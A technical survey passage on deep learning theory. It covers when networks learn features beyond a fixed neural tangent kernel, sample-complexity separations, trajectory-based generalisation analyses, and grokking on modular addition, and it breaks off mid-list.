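A network can count as feature-learning under one of these definitions but not another. Yang and Hu mention a linear network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer trains. The output is linear in the trained weights, so the tangent kernel is constant, however much the hidden activations change.

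### Feature learning in infinitely wide networks

Whether a network keeps learning features as it widens depends on how its output and learning rate scale with the width. One example is a network with m hidden units and output f(x) = s Σ v_j σ(w_j x), where each v_j is +1 or −1 and x is a single number. One gradient step with learning rate η moves each weight, and so each hidden activation, by about ηs. These movements all push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about ηms². For the output to change by order 1, η must be about 1/(ms²), and each activation then moves by about 1/(ms).

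With the usual s = 1/√m, the activations move by about 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. With s = 1/m, they move by order 1 at any width. In a network with 10,000 units, the two movements are about 0.01 and 1. Setting s = 1/m also makes the initial output vanish as the network widens, because the output is then an average of m terms with random signs. Theorists call the infinite-width limit with s = 1/m the mean-field limit, since only the overall distribution of the units matters.

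Yang and Hu extend the idea to fully connected networks of any depth with the maximal update parametrisation, which sets how each layer's initial weights and learning rate scale with the width. The table compares it with the scaling behind the tangent-kernel limit and with PyTorch's default scaling at the largest learning rate that keeps training stable. All three start the first-layer weights at order 1 and the weights between hidden layers at order 1/√m.

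| | Tangent-kernel scaling | Software default | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size of output weights | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Learning rate, first layer | 1 | 1/m | m |
| Learning rate, between hidden layers | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Movement of last hidden activations | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 |

Under the maximal update rules, one step changes each weight between hidden layers by about 1/m, far less than its starting size of 1/√m. The m changes that feed into a unit point the same way and add up to order 1. The random starting weights mostly cancel, so their total is also of order 1. The unit's input can therefore change by as much as its starting value while every weight stays close to where it began. The updates are called maximal because, as *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021)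 explains, giving any layer a larger multiplier would make the activations or their changes grow without limit as the network widens. These rules are also the basis for reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one.

Yang and Hu prove that under any such scaling that is stable and lets the output change, the network in the limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. An infinitely wide network can therefore still learn features. The proof covers networks that use tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU and are trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. It requires a non-linear activation because the linear network described above falls into both categories. The software default leads to a fixed kernel in the limit, although finite networks that use it do learn features.

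Yang and Hu also computed the feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of learning a vector for each word from text, and for classifying handwritten characters from a handful of examples. On both tasks, the feature-learning limit outperformed the kernel limit and finite networks, whose performance approached that of the feature-learning limit as they widened. The kernel limit's word vectors were essentially random.

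A fixed kernel also restricts what a network can gain from pretraining on another task. Pretraining can change only the starting function f_0, and after training on the new task, only the part of f_0 that the new data do not correct remains. In the discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on a forum for AI researchers, the post's author points out that this remaining part helps only if the old outputs suit the new task directly. If the new labels are the old ones with their signs reversed, it makes predictions worse, even though the same features matter for both tasks.

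### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a lower bound on the error of methods based on kernels that treat every direction in the input space alike. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and d is large, no such method can learn the part of a target that has degree k or higher from substantially fewer than d^k examples. Kernel regression with little or no ridge achieves the best error the bound allows. The bound applies to the infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, if the initial weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance within each layer.

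The kernel could represent the target, but there are too few examples to learn it. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million independent functions of degree four, and the kernel has the same eigenvalue for all of them. Since the learnabilities of all functions sum to the number of examples, a million examples give each of these functions a learnability of at most 0.23, even if the target contains only one of them.

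The target x₁⁴ depends on a single coordinate. For Gaussian inputs, three quarters of its variance comes from a quadratic part and one quarter from a degree-four part. By the calculation above, the kernel's squared error is still at least 15 per cent of the variance after a million examples.

A network can do much better than a fixed kernel if it finds the relevant direction. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a result for the target σ(w·x), a single hidden unit with an unknown weight vector w. Gradient descent on one such unit learns the target from about d log d examples in d dimensions, or 460 when d = 100, ignoring constants. If σ is not a polynomial, a kernel's error on this target stays above zero even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d. The comparison favours the network because the network has the same form as the target.

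Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved a more general result. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions out of d. They train a two-layer ReLU network as follows:

1. Estimate the constant and linear parts of the target and subtract them from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay chosen to cancel the initial weights exactly.
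3. Redraw the biases at random, freeze the first layer and train only the output weights.

Let H be the target's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs, averaged over all inputs. After the second step, a unit that started with weight vector w has new weights roughly proportional to Hw. The target does not vary in irrelevant directions, so Hw has no component along them, and the first layer's output no longer depends on them.

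A finite training set adds noise to this step. If there is one relevant direction, a random w of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d along it, while the noise in the gradient has length about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about d². In general, the network needs about d²r + dr^p examples. The table gives values for 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

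| Target | Fixed kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 4, one relevant direction | d⁴ = 100,000,000 | d² + d = 10,100 |
| Degree 4, two relevant directions | d⁴ = 100,000,000 | 2d² + 16d = 21,600 |
| Degree 6, two relevant directions | d⁶ = 1,000,000,000,000 | 2d² + 64d = 26,400 |

These numbers are only orders of magnitude. Counting the independent degree-four functions instead of using d⁴ gives 4.4 million for the kernel, which is still more than 400 times the network's figure in the first row.

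The theorem requires H to have rank r, so every relevant direction must appear in the average second derivatives. The target x₁⁴ meets this condition, but x₁³ − 3x₁, which Ghorbani and colleagues use to illustrate the weakness of kernels, does not, because its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero. The two theorems together therefore do not establish a separation between networks and kernels for that target. Damian and colleagues also show that the condition matters. Without it, by a heuristic argument, there are polynomials of a single direction that no gradient-based learner can learn from fewer than about d^(p/2) examples, or a million for degree p = 6 in d = 100 dimensions.

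The learned first layer can also be reused to fit a new degree-p polynomial of the same r directions. Retraining the output weights takes about r^p examples, regardless of d. For two directions and degree four, that is 16 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 21,600 when training from scratch.

### A separation that holds for every input distribution

Both theorems assume a particular input distribution, and the lower bound covers only kernels that treat all directions alike. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed both restrictions. The result settles an open question that Feldman and colleagues (2026) posed at COLT, a learning theory conference. They asked whether a natural gradient-trained network that can learn a class of functions under every input distribution must take at least about as long as learning with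 the best fixed features.

Dimension complexity is the standard measure of how many fixed features a class of functions requires. It is the smallest number of features in a single feature map such that every function in the class is the sign of some weighted sum of those features. The map can be anything, as long as it does not depend on which function supplies the labels.

In Barzilai's class, the input has m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden condition that requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The label is +1 if at least one block meets its condition and −1 otherwise. The learner knows where the blocks are but not the conditions. Earlier work had shown that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Patel (2026) had also found a faster algorithm for learning the class, but it was specialised and did not train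 a neural network.

Barzilai's network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and each unit receives the bits of one block together with their negations. Training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes a single step, using only the sign of each gradient component. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise to every hidden bias for each example.
2. The hidden layer stays fixed, and stochastic gradient descent trains the output weights on new examples.

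The noise in the first stage makes a few units active on only a small group of positive examples. The step then makes each of these units count how many of the bits and negations that were 0 throughout its group are 1 in a new input. If every example in the group met the block's condition, this count includes every violation of the condition. Weighted sums of these counts can approximate a function that is 1 if there are no violations and 0 otherwise. Finding the output weights in the second stage is a convex problem.

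Useful units are rare, so the layer must be very wide. The number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, which measures the cost of training, is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

where ε is the permitted error rate. The exponent grows more slowly than m, so for large m the cost is far below the dimension complexity. Expressed in terms of the training time R, fixed features need a dimension of at least R^(C(log R)^(1/3)) for some constant C > 0, which is more than any fixed power of R.

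The theorem shows what is possible in principle and does not describe practical training. If all the unstated constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, the resources required would fall below 2^m only when m reached several hundred million, and training would become infeasible at much smaller values of m. The architecture also has the block structure built in. However, the theorem does rule out the idea that learned features help only because theorists choose convenient input distributions.

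### Comparisons on images

Real images are neither Gaussian nor adversarial, so only experiments can show how large the advantage is in practice. Damian and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Arora and others in which the infinite-width kernel lost more than 20 per cent in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 relative to a deep network with the best available regularisation. Some of that difference may come from the regularisation. In the forum discussion, the post's author cites a study that compared finite networks with their own initial kernels. The networks' advantage was 0.5 per cent on MNIST, 13 per cent on CIFAR and 18 per cent on a subset of ImageNet.

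Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe such comparisons, including one by Lee and others in 2020, as having mixed results. They note that which method does better can depend on the size of the training set and the training settings. They therefore compared how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. If error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, β measures this speed.

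Their main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used the same optimiser to train three models: a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, that network's empirical tangent kernel at initialisation, and the corresponding infinite-width kernel.

| Model | Exponent β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
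| Initial empirical kernel | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Network | 0.307 | 10-fold |

The network kept its advantage when the researchers changed the training settings. Its exponent was 0.333 when they tripled the learning rate and 0.262 when they divided it by ten. Using the full training set in each step, or removing momentum or early stopping, gave values between 0.29 and 0.31. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of about 0.28.

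Vyas and colleagues used the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel at infinite width, so a sufficiently wide network must lose its advantage over that kernel. With 4,000 training examples, the network's test error first fell as width increased, then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a second task, classifying photographed house numbers as odd or even, with 1,000 training examples and widths up to 4,096.

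### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when the kernel changes during training. They trained residual networks and a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At various points they stopped ordinary training, linearised the network and trained the linearised version to the end. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and after three to four passes through the data it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. After that it changed at a steady, slower rate. Linearising after 15 to 45 per cent of the training time was enough to match the fully trained network.

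This last result partly reflects what the network had already learned, because a linearised network starts from the current outputs as well as the current kernel. Vyas and colleagues avoided this by discarding the outputs and fitting the extracted kernel to the data from scratch. They also disputed the idea of a fast phase followed by a slow one. In their network, trained on 64,000 images, the kernel hardly improved during the first half of the first pass through the data. After that, its test error fell as a power law in training time.

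The two sets of measurements are compatible because an error curve that is straight on logarithmic axes falls quickly at first and then slows on an ordinary time axis. The error falls by the same proportion between passes 1 and 2 as between passes 10 and 20. Whether the kernel settles early matters for theory because, if it did, the fixed-kernel formulas could describe the rest of training. The results of Vyas and colleagues suggest that no early checkpoint provides a kernel good enough for those formulas to do so.

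The extracted kernel also keeps improving as the network is trained on more data. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, extracted each network's final kernel and fitted it to only 500 examples. The kernel's test error continued to fall as the network's training set grew. A kernel taken from a network trained on 64,000 images had a scaling exponent of only 0.097, lower than that of the initial kernel, but this does not make it a worse predictor. It already contained information from 64,000 labels, so it needed few examples to do well and gained less from additional ones.

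### When finite width matters

Finite width can also increase test error, because a finite network's initial kernel depends on its random weights and this randomness makes its predictions less accurate. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied when this effect becomes important. They trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials of the input's component along a single direction, using 20 training sets and 20 random initialisations for each combination of settings.

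Lazy networks were always worse than the infinite-width kernel. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks with different initial weights removed most of the difference, which shows that the random initialisation caused it. This randomness accounted for half the test error once the number of training examples P reached roughly the square root of the width N. On this task, the infinite-width error falls as 1/P² and the variance due to random weights is about 1/N, so the two are equal when P is √N. At a width of 1,000, that is about 32 examples, up to a constant. By the same reasoning, a task whose error fell only as 1/P would reach this point at about N examples.

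Networks that learned features did better than lazy ones. They outperformed the infinite-width kernel at intermediate training-set sizes, and random initialisation became a serious problem only with more data. With enough data, they too fell behind the kernel. Among wide residual networks trained on CIFAR, feature-learning networks likewise beat lazy ones and gained less from averaging.

A finite width adds noise to the kernel but also lets the kernel adapt. Vyas and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments. The finite network's initial kernel did worse than the infinite-width kernel and improved as the width grew, while the trained network did better than either. Atanasov and colleagues found that regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's test error at every training-set size they tried. We can therefore attribute the network's advantage over a fixed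 kernel to the change in its kernel.

### When feature learning does not help

Göring and colleagues compared networks with their tangent kernels as the training set grew. On staircase functions, which are sums of products where each product adds inputs to an earlier one, the network was better by orders of magnitude beyond about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples. A fixed kernel can also do better than a network, as it did when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 using the initial kernel's eigenvectors.

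Göring and colleagues argue from results like these that researchers should distinguish the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. Strength is how much the network's representations change. They measure quality by the feature-learning gap, which is the test error of kernel regression with the network's tangent kernel minus the test error of the network, with both trained on the same training set.

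To find out whether measures of strength also indicate quality, they trained networks on true and on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels leave nothing useful to learn, so a measure of quality should distinguish the two cases. They tested measures from all three families of definitions:

- **Change in the tangent kernel.** For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, it changed more with true labels from about 3,000 examples onwards. That difference disappeared when the researchers altered the output scale by a factor of 100, while test error stayed almost the same.
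- **Number of features in use.** They counted how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel accounted for 95 per cent of the trained output. The counts did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones on either dataset.
- **Dedicated directions.** They measured how far each feature had a dimension of the hidden layer to itself. With 20,000 examples, the first layer showed a distinctive pattern for true labels only, but the pattern faded in deeper layers and depended on training settings such as the output scale.

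These experiments show that a large change in representation is not sufficient for good generalisation. Feature learning may still be necessary, since no fixed kernel in the study came close to the networks on staircase functions with enough data. Comparing true and shuffled labels is an extreme test. A measure that fails it might still rank networks that were all trained on true labels, which is the comparison practitioners usually need.

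The feature-learning gap avoids these problems because it compares test errors directly, but it depends on the size of the training set. A network could show no benefit from feature learning when trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, yet benefit from it when trained on all 50,000.

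## Analyses that let the tangent kernel change

A network that learns features still obeys the kernel equation. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

dr/dt = −(1/n) K_t r,

where K_t is the kernel matrix at time t. Only the constancy of K_t is special to the lazy regime. Adding up the changes over a run gives the output on any input x at time T:

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/n) ∫ k_t(x)·r_t dt,

where k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This formula is exact however much the kernel changes. With a fixed kernel, the initial network and the labels determine everything on the right-hand side. With a changing kernel, we have to train the network to find out what K_t and r_t are, and by then we could simply test it.

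An analysis that needs the whole training path cannot predict test error before training. It may still estimate test error without held-out labels, or explain why one run generalised better than another.

### Linearising at every step

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, linearise the network afresh at each training step instead of once at the start. Their approximation of the trained network is

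f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ ∇f(x; θ_{t−1})·(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

The approximation uses the parameters' actual movements, so it also covers momentum and optimisers such as AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update. The test used a three-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained to distinguish 3s from 5s on 1,000 MNIST images. At small learning rates, the approximation's average error on test images was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the network linearised at initialisation. AdamW makes larger updates than plain stochastic gradient descent, so the approximation needed a smaller learning rate to be as accurate.

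This accuracy concerns the outputs of a network that has already been through training, so it is not a forecast. The approximation is useful because it shows how each prediction depends on the labels. With the squared loss, every step adds a weighted sum of the training labels to the output, and the final prediction has the form

s(x)·y + c(x),

where c(x) comes from the initial function. Jeffares and colleagues measure the complexity of the predictions on m inputs by the number of effective parameters, p = (n/m) Σ ‖s(x_j)‖².

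In the two-example model, each training output ends up equal to its own label, so p is 2 on the training inputs. The prediction on the unseen input with output gradient (0.6, 0.8) is −0.47y₁ + 1.33y₂, which gives p = 4.0. If the weights s are fixed, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²‖s(x)‖² to the squared error on x, or about 2σ² for this unseen input.

Jeffares and colleagues used the measure to study double descent in networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, p on the training images kept rising. On test images, p began to fall once the networks were wide enough to fit every training label, and test error fell with it. Computing p requires test inputs but not their labels, so we can observe this sign of good generalisation without labelled test data.

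The measure p has two limitations. First, a network whose output does not depend on its training labels has p = 0 however large its errors, so p does not measure whether the network has learned the target. Second, in a feature-learning network the weights s(x) depend on the labels because the kernels do. Changing one label would change the weights as well as the sum, so σ²‖s(x)‖² no longer gives the exact effect of noise.

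The same formula helps to compare networks with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and often beat networks on tabular data. A tree's kernel weights are never negative and always sum to 1, while a tangent kernel can take very large values on an unusual input. On a dataset of house prices, Jeffares and colleagues tested both models on growing shares of inputs far from the centre of the data. The network's error grew faster than the trees' error, and so did the size of its kernel weights relative to those seen in training. Large kernel weights can serve here as a warning about particular inputs before anyone has labelled them. Calculating them requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably prohibitive for very large networks.

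### The effective Gram matrix

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *An Effective Gram Matrix Characterizes Generalization in Deep Networks*, follow the generalisation gap itself along the path. Train a network on all n examples, then retrain it from the same starting point with one example left out. Let Δ be the amount by which leaving an example out raises the loss on that example, averaged over all n. Under mild conditions, Δ is close to the expected generalisation gap. It obeys

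dΔ/dt = −cΔ + ε.

The term ε measures how fast the missing example drives the two runs apart. It depends only on the per-example loss gradients g_i and their mean ḡ:

ε = (mean ‖g_i‖² − ‖ḡ‖²) / (n − 1).

In terms of Chatterjee and Zielinski's coherence α, this equals mean ‖g_i‖² · (1 − α)/(n − 1). Large, poorly aligned gradients therefore widen the gap fastest. The contraction factor c measures how strongly training pulls the two runs back together, an effect that the older bounds based on sums of gradient norms leave out.

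Let P_t be the matrix that turns the initial residual into the residual at time t, so that r_t = P_t r_0. Solving the equation for the squared loss gives

Δ(T) = r_0ᵀ Q r_0 / n, with Q = (1/(n − 1)) ∫ P_tᵀ (diag K_t − K_t/n) P_t e^(−C_t) dt,

where diag K_t keeps only the diagonal of the kernel matrix and C_t is the integral of c from t to T. Q is the effective Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues have the opposite meaning to those of the tangent kernel, because a target generalises well if its residual lies along eigenvectors of Q with small eigenvalues.

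Yang and Chaudhari trained a fully connected network, LeNet-5 and a wide residual network with full-batch gradient descent. They used about 1,100 examples and left out 100 at a time. The table compares the estimated and measured cross-entropy test loss.

| Network | Data | Estimated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, ten classes | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST, ten classes | 0.24 | 0.20 |
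| Fully connected | CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Wide residual | CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.111 | 0.107 |

These estimates are far closer to the gap than most generalisation bounds, but they are not predictions, because computing c requires the retrained networks and their losses on the omitted examples, and its formula has Δ in the denominator. The close agreement therefore mainly confirms that leaving examples out approximates the gap and that the numerical integration works. Yang and Chaudhari acknowledge that cross-validation would be enough if the only goal were to predict the gap.

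The matrix can also be used to break down the gap by direction. On MNIST, 98 per cent of the initial residual lay in directions that accounted for less than 3 per cent of the sum of Q's eigenvalues. With random labels, more of the residual lay in directions with large eigenvalues, although that comparison used only 50 examples. On the CIFAR-10 task, the wide residual network had by far the smallest gap, and its mean eigenvalue was 0.53, compared with 10.06 for the fully connected network and 8.44 for LeNet-5.

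A calculation for linear regression shows why it can help to follow the training path. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, equally likely and at right angles, with labels +1 and −1. A model trained on both makes no errors, so the generalisation gap comes only from training sets that contain just one of them. With 20 examples, the chance of that is about 2 in a million. The bound of Arora and colleagues gives 0.45, because it depends on how far the weights move and cannot account for the agreement among examples of the same input.

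### The kernel integrated over training

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, accumulate the tangent kernel over the run in the matrix

W = ∫ P_tᵀ K_t P_t dt.

For the squared loss, r_0ᵀWr_0/n² is the total fall in training loss. They call the directions in which W is zero the reservoir and the rest the signal channel, and prove that the part of the initial residual in the reservoir has no effect on any test output. If h is a reservoir direction, then hᵀWh = 0. Up to a constant, hᵀWh is the integral of the squared speed at which h would move the parameters, so h never moves them and cannot change any output.

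Litman and Guo use the reservoir to explain benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels and still predicts well. Their own formulas limit this explanation. For the squared loss,

W = (n/2)(I − P_TᵀP_T),

so W records only how much of each direction training has removed. In the two-example model at time 2.6, its eigenvalues are 0.99 for the pattern (1, 1) and 0.41 for (1, −1). By the end of training both are 1, and W contains no information about which labels were easy. A residual that the network has fitted completely has no part in the reservoir. The reservoir can protect test predictions from noise that training leaves unfitted, as early stopping does, but it offers no protection from noise that the network has fitted.

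A second theorem links training and test outputs. For the squared loss, there is a matrix A such that

change in test outputs = A × change in training outputs,

even if the kernel changes a great deal. With a fixed kernel, A reduces to the usual formula k(x)·K⁻¹. In an experiment where the kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size, applying A to the training outputs gave test outputs with a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 0.165. Since the theorem is exact, the error presumably comes from finite steps and numerical approximation.

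To compute A, however, we need the kernel between training and test inputs throughout the run, which would already let us compute the test outputs directly. Litman and Guo also prove that the training outputs and training kernel matrices do not determine the test outputs. Adding a term ψ(x)φ(θ) to any network, where ψ is zero at every training input but not at some test input, leaves both unchanged throughout training but changes the test outputs.

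Assuming that the network is a smooth function of its input rules out such constructions. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface and the network has m derivatives there, the part of the test outputs that the training outputs cannot determine shrinks as n^(−(m/d − 1/2)), where n is the number of training examples. With d = 20 and m = 11, halving that part takes about a million times as many examples, so the guarantee is useful only for low-dimensional data or very smooth networks.

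One part of the theory does look ahead, by a single step. It relies on the fact that gradient agreement within a batch of new examples gives an unbiased estimate of how fast a step will reduce test loss. Applying this to each parameter separately, in a batch of b examples, gives a rule: update the parameter only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its gradient across the batch. For a batch of two, this means that both gradients have the same sign.

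Litman and Guo added the rule to AdamW and trained a network to solve a differential equation from noisy starting data. Ordinary AdamW, even with its best tuning, needed 2.4 times as many iterations to reach the target error. The guarantee holds only while the examples are new.

### The kernel after training

A simpler approach uses only the kernel at the end of the training path. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) compares the finite network's tangent kernel before and after training by using each in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin. The trained kernel did better, and most of the improvement came in the first few passes through the data. For much of training, the classifier built on the current kernel had a much lower test error than the network.

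Vyas and colleagues refitted the final kernel to the network's training examples and got nearly the network's accuracy, which the initial kernel did not reach. Yang and Chaudhari took kernels from seven points in one training run, and the generalisation gap of kernel regression fell steadily from 0.67 with the earliest kernel to 0.27 with the latest. The pattern also appears outside image classification. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), regression with the trained kernel performed about as well as the network, while the untrained kernel's errors were four to ten times as large.

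These results show that most of what the network has learned is in the final kernel. They can't be used to predict test error before training, and they don't explain why training produced a good kernel.

Late in training the kernel nearly stops changing, so the remaining steps amount to kernel regression on the residuals. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) bases a training method on this observation. It argues that the trained kernel can replace the network entirely, and proposes adjusting the parameters to make the kernel itself generalise. The method minimises the kernel alignment risk estimator of Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, which needs only the training set.

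The experiments use MNIST, the Higgs data and 121 small datasets from a public repository. The researchers chose the method's settings by accuracy on held-out data, so the experiments do not test whether the estimate could have replaced such data.

### Can a kernel that has seen the labels support a bound?

The estimator's derivation assumes a kernel chosen without the training labels. Minimising the estimate over kernels breaks that assumption and can make the estimate very inaccurate. Adding γh(x)h(x′) to a kernel, where h is the function that regression with the kernel learns, can lower the estimate without changing any prediction. In the two-example model with labels (1, −1), the estimate is 3.24 for the original kernel, 0.81 with γ = 1 and 0.027 with γ = 10. For larger training sets, the estimate also falls towards zero as γ grows, whether the labels follow a rule or are random.

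The bound of Arora and colleagues fails in the same way when applied to a kernel built from the labels. For 1,000 examples with random labels of +1 and −1, adding yyᵀ to the kernel matrix gives a new matrix K for which yᵀK⁻¹y is below 1. The main term of the bound, adjusted for K's larger diagonal, is then below 0.08, although the true error rate is 50 per cent.

The most direct remedy is to split the data, training the network on one half and using the resulting kernel to fit a regression on the other. The kernel is then independent of the second half's labels, so the fixed-kernel theorems apply to that regression without modification. However, each stage has only half the labels, and the guarantee covers the kernel regression, not the network.

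Another remedy is to prove a new bound that accounts for the kernel's dependence on the data. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the loss path kernel, which is the inner product of two examples' loss gradients integrated over training. The proof combines Rademacher complexity with an analysis of how stable gradient flow is when the training set changes. The bound depends on the norm of the training-loss gradient along the path, and it correlated well with the true generalisation gap in the paper's experiments on real data. Although the bound is evaluated on a completed run, it is valid because the proof accounts for the labels' influence on the kernel.

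Kharel and colleagues reach a bound from the end of training alone, by asking how much each prediction would change if a label changed. For a network at a minimum of the squared loss plus a ridge penalty, the answer is

∂f(x_j)/∂y_k = (1/n) ∇f(x_j)·H⁻¹∇f(x_k),

where H is the Hessian of the penalised loss at the trained parameters. H includes the second derivatives of the network, so the formula accounts for the shift in the features as well as the shift in the fit. If the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the variance of a prediction is at most σ² times its average squared sensitivity to the labels. Averaging over the training inputs leads to the effective dimension D, which counts the directions in which the trained network can follow its labels. Replacing one label then changes the predictions by an average squared amount of at most 4σ²D/n.

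This argument allows the kernel to depend on the labels, but it assumes that the minimum chosen by the learning rule moves smoothly as the labels vary. This assumption can fail when a small change in a label sends training to a different minimum. The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose solution depends on the path of gradient descent rather than on a penalty.

The effective dimension is small if the output gradients on the training inputs form a few tight clusters. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, inputs that activate the same units have similar gradients, so the number of activation patterns in use gives a rough count of the clusters. In one experiment with 2,048 inputs on a four-dimensional surface, this number was orders of magnitude below the network's 51,712 parameters, but the number of inputs is a fairer comparison because there cannot be more patterns in use than inputs.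 The effective dimension computed from the output gradients on the same examples was much lower after training than at initialisation, which is more informative than the pattern count.

Scores based on the trained gradients also tracked the measured gaps on artificial and real data, but the bound is loose. For ordinary linear regression with 20 parameters, 1,000 examples and noise variance 0.1, the exact expected gap is 0.002 and the bound is 0.032. We can use the bound to show that a trained network's features have made it less sensitive to label noise, but not to predict which networks will learn such features.

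## Grokking in small networks as a test case

Grokking is a long delay between fitting a training set and generalising from it. A small network fits its training examples early but predicts badly on new ones for most of the run, then becomes almost perfectly accurate on them with no change in the data or settings. Power and colleagues discovered the effect in 2022 in transformers trained on small arithmetic tasks. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 29, for example, 20 and 15 give 6. Researchers train on some of the p² possible pairs and test on the rest.

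The delay between fitting the training set and generalising can be long. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Chopra, 2026) reports experiments in which every one-layer transformer fitted its training set within 250 steps but took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy.

Grokking is a hard test for gradient measures because training loss is already close to zero when test error changes completely, so the per-example loss gradients are tiny both before and after. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer eventually learns. It represents the inputs by sines and cosines, called Fourier features, and scores each candidate answer c by adding the terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for several frequencies k. For p = 29 and all 14 frequencies, the correct answer scores 14 and every other answer scores −0.5.

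### Why a fixed kernel fails on modular addition

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network in the lazy regime cannot reach a small squared error on modular addition unless it trains on a constant fraction of all possible examples. The theorem covers kernel methods that give no number a special role, including those that use the tangent kernels of ordinary networks, which take one-hot inputs and start from random weights.

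The fixed total learnability of a kernel, described earlier, leads to a bound of the same kind:

1. Treat each triple (a, b, c) as an input, with label p if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The label averages 1. After subtracting 1, it averages zero over any one of the three numbers when the other two stay fixed.
2. The functions with this property form a space of dimension (p − 1)³.
3. Renaming the values of a, b and c separately makes no difference to the kernel's average behaviour. By symmetry, every function in this space then has the same average learnability.
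4. With n training triples, the learnabilities of all functions add up to n, so each function in the space gets at most n/(p − 1)³. The average squared error is therefore at least (1 − n/(p − 1)³)² times the target's variance.

For p = 47, reducing the error to a quarter of the variance takes at least 48,668 triples, or 47 per cent of the total.

A predictor with a large squared error can still be accurate if it gives the correct answers the highest scores. But we should expect low accuracy too from a very wide fully connected network, because its kernel depends only on how many numbers two pairs have in common in the same position. Suppose the pair (3, 5) is missing from the training set. Every training pair that begins with 3 or ends with 5 has a sum other than 8, so the most similar examples all raise the scores of wrong answers, and kernel regression does worse than guessing.

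Regression with the same initial kernel can still fit every training label. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network with quadratic activations, this requires a width of only about p, up to logarithmic factors. Lazy training therefore explains both the early fit to the training set and the poor test error.

A network that learns features also treats all renamed versions of the addition table alike, but training can adapt its features to the labels. Mohamadi and colleagues show that a network trained on slightly more than a fraction 1/p of all possible triples generalises if it fits them and its largest weight is small enough. For p = 47 that fraction is about 2 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network that classifies pairs, they prove that a fraction of about p^(−1/3) is enough. This is 28 per cent for p = 47, so the theoretical advantage is large only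 for much larger p.

### The delayed move to feature learning

These results support an explanation that Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, had proposed. The network first fits its training set with nearly fixed features, approaching the kernel regression solution, and only later learns features that generalise. They expect grokking under three conditions:

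- The initial tangent kernel aligns poorly with the target.
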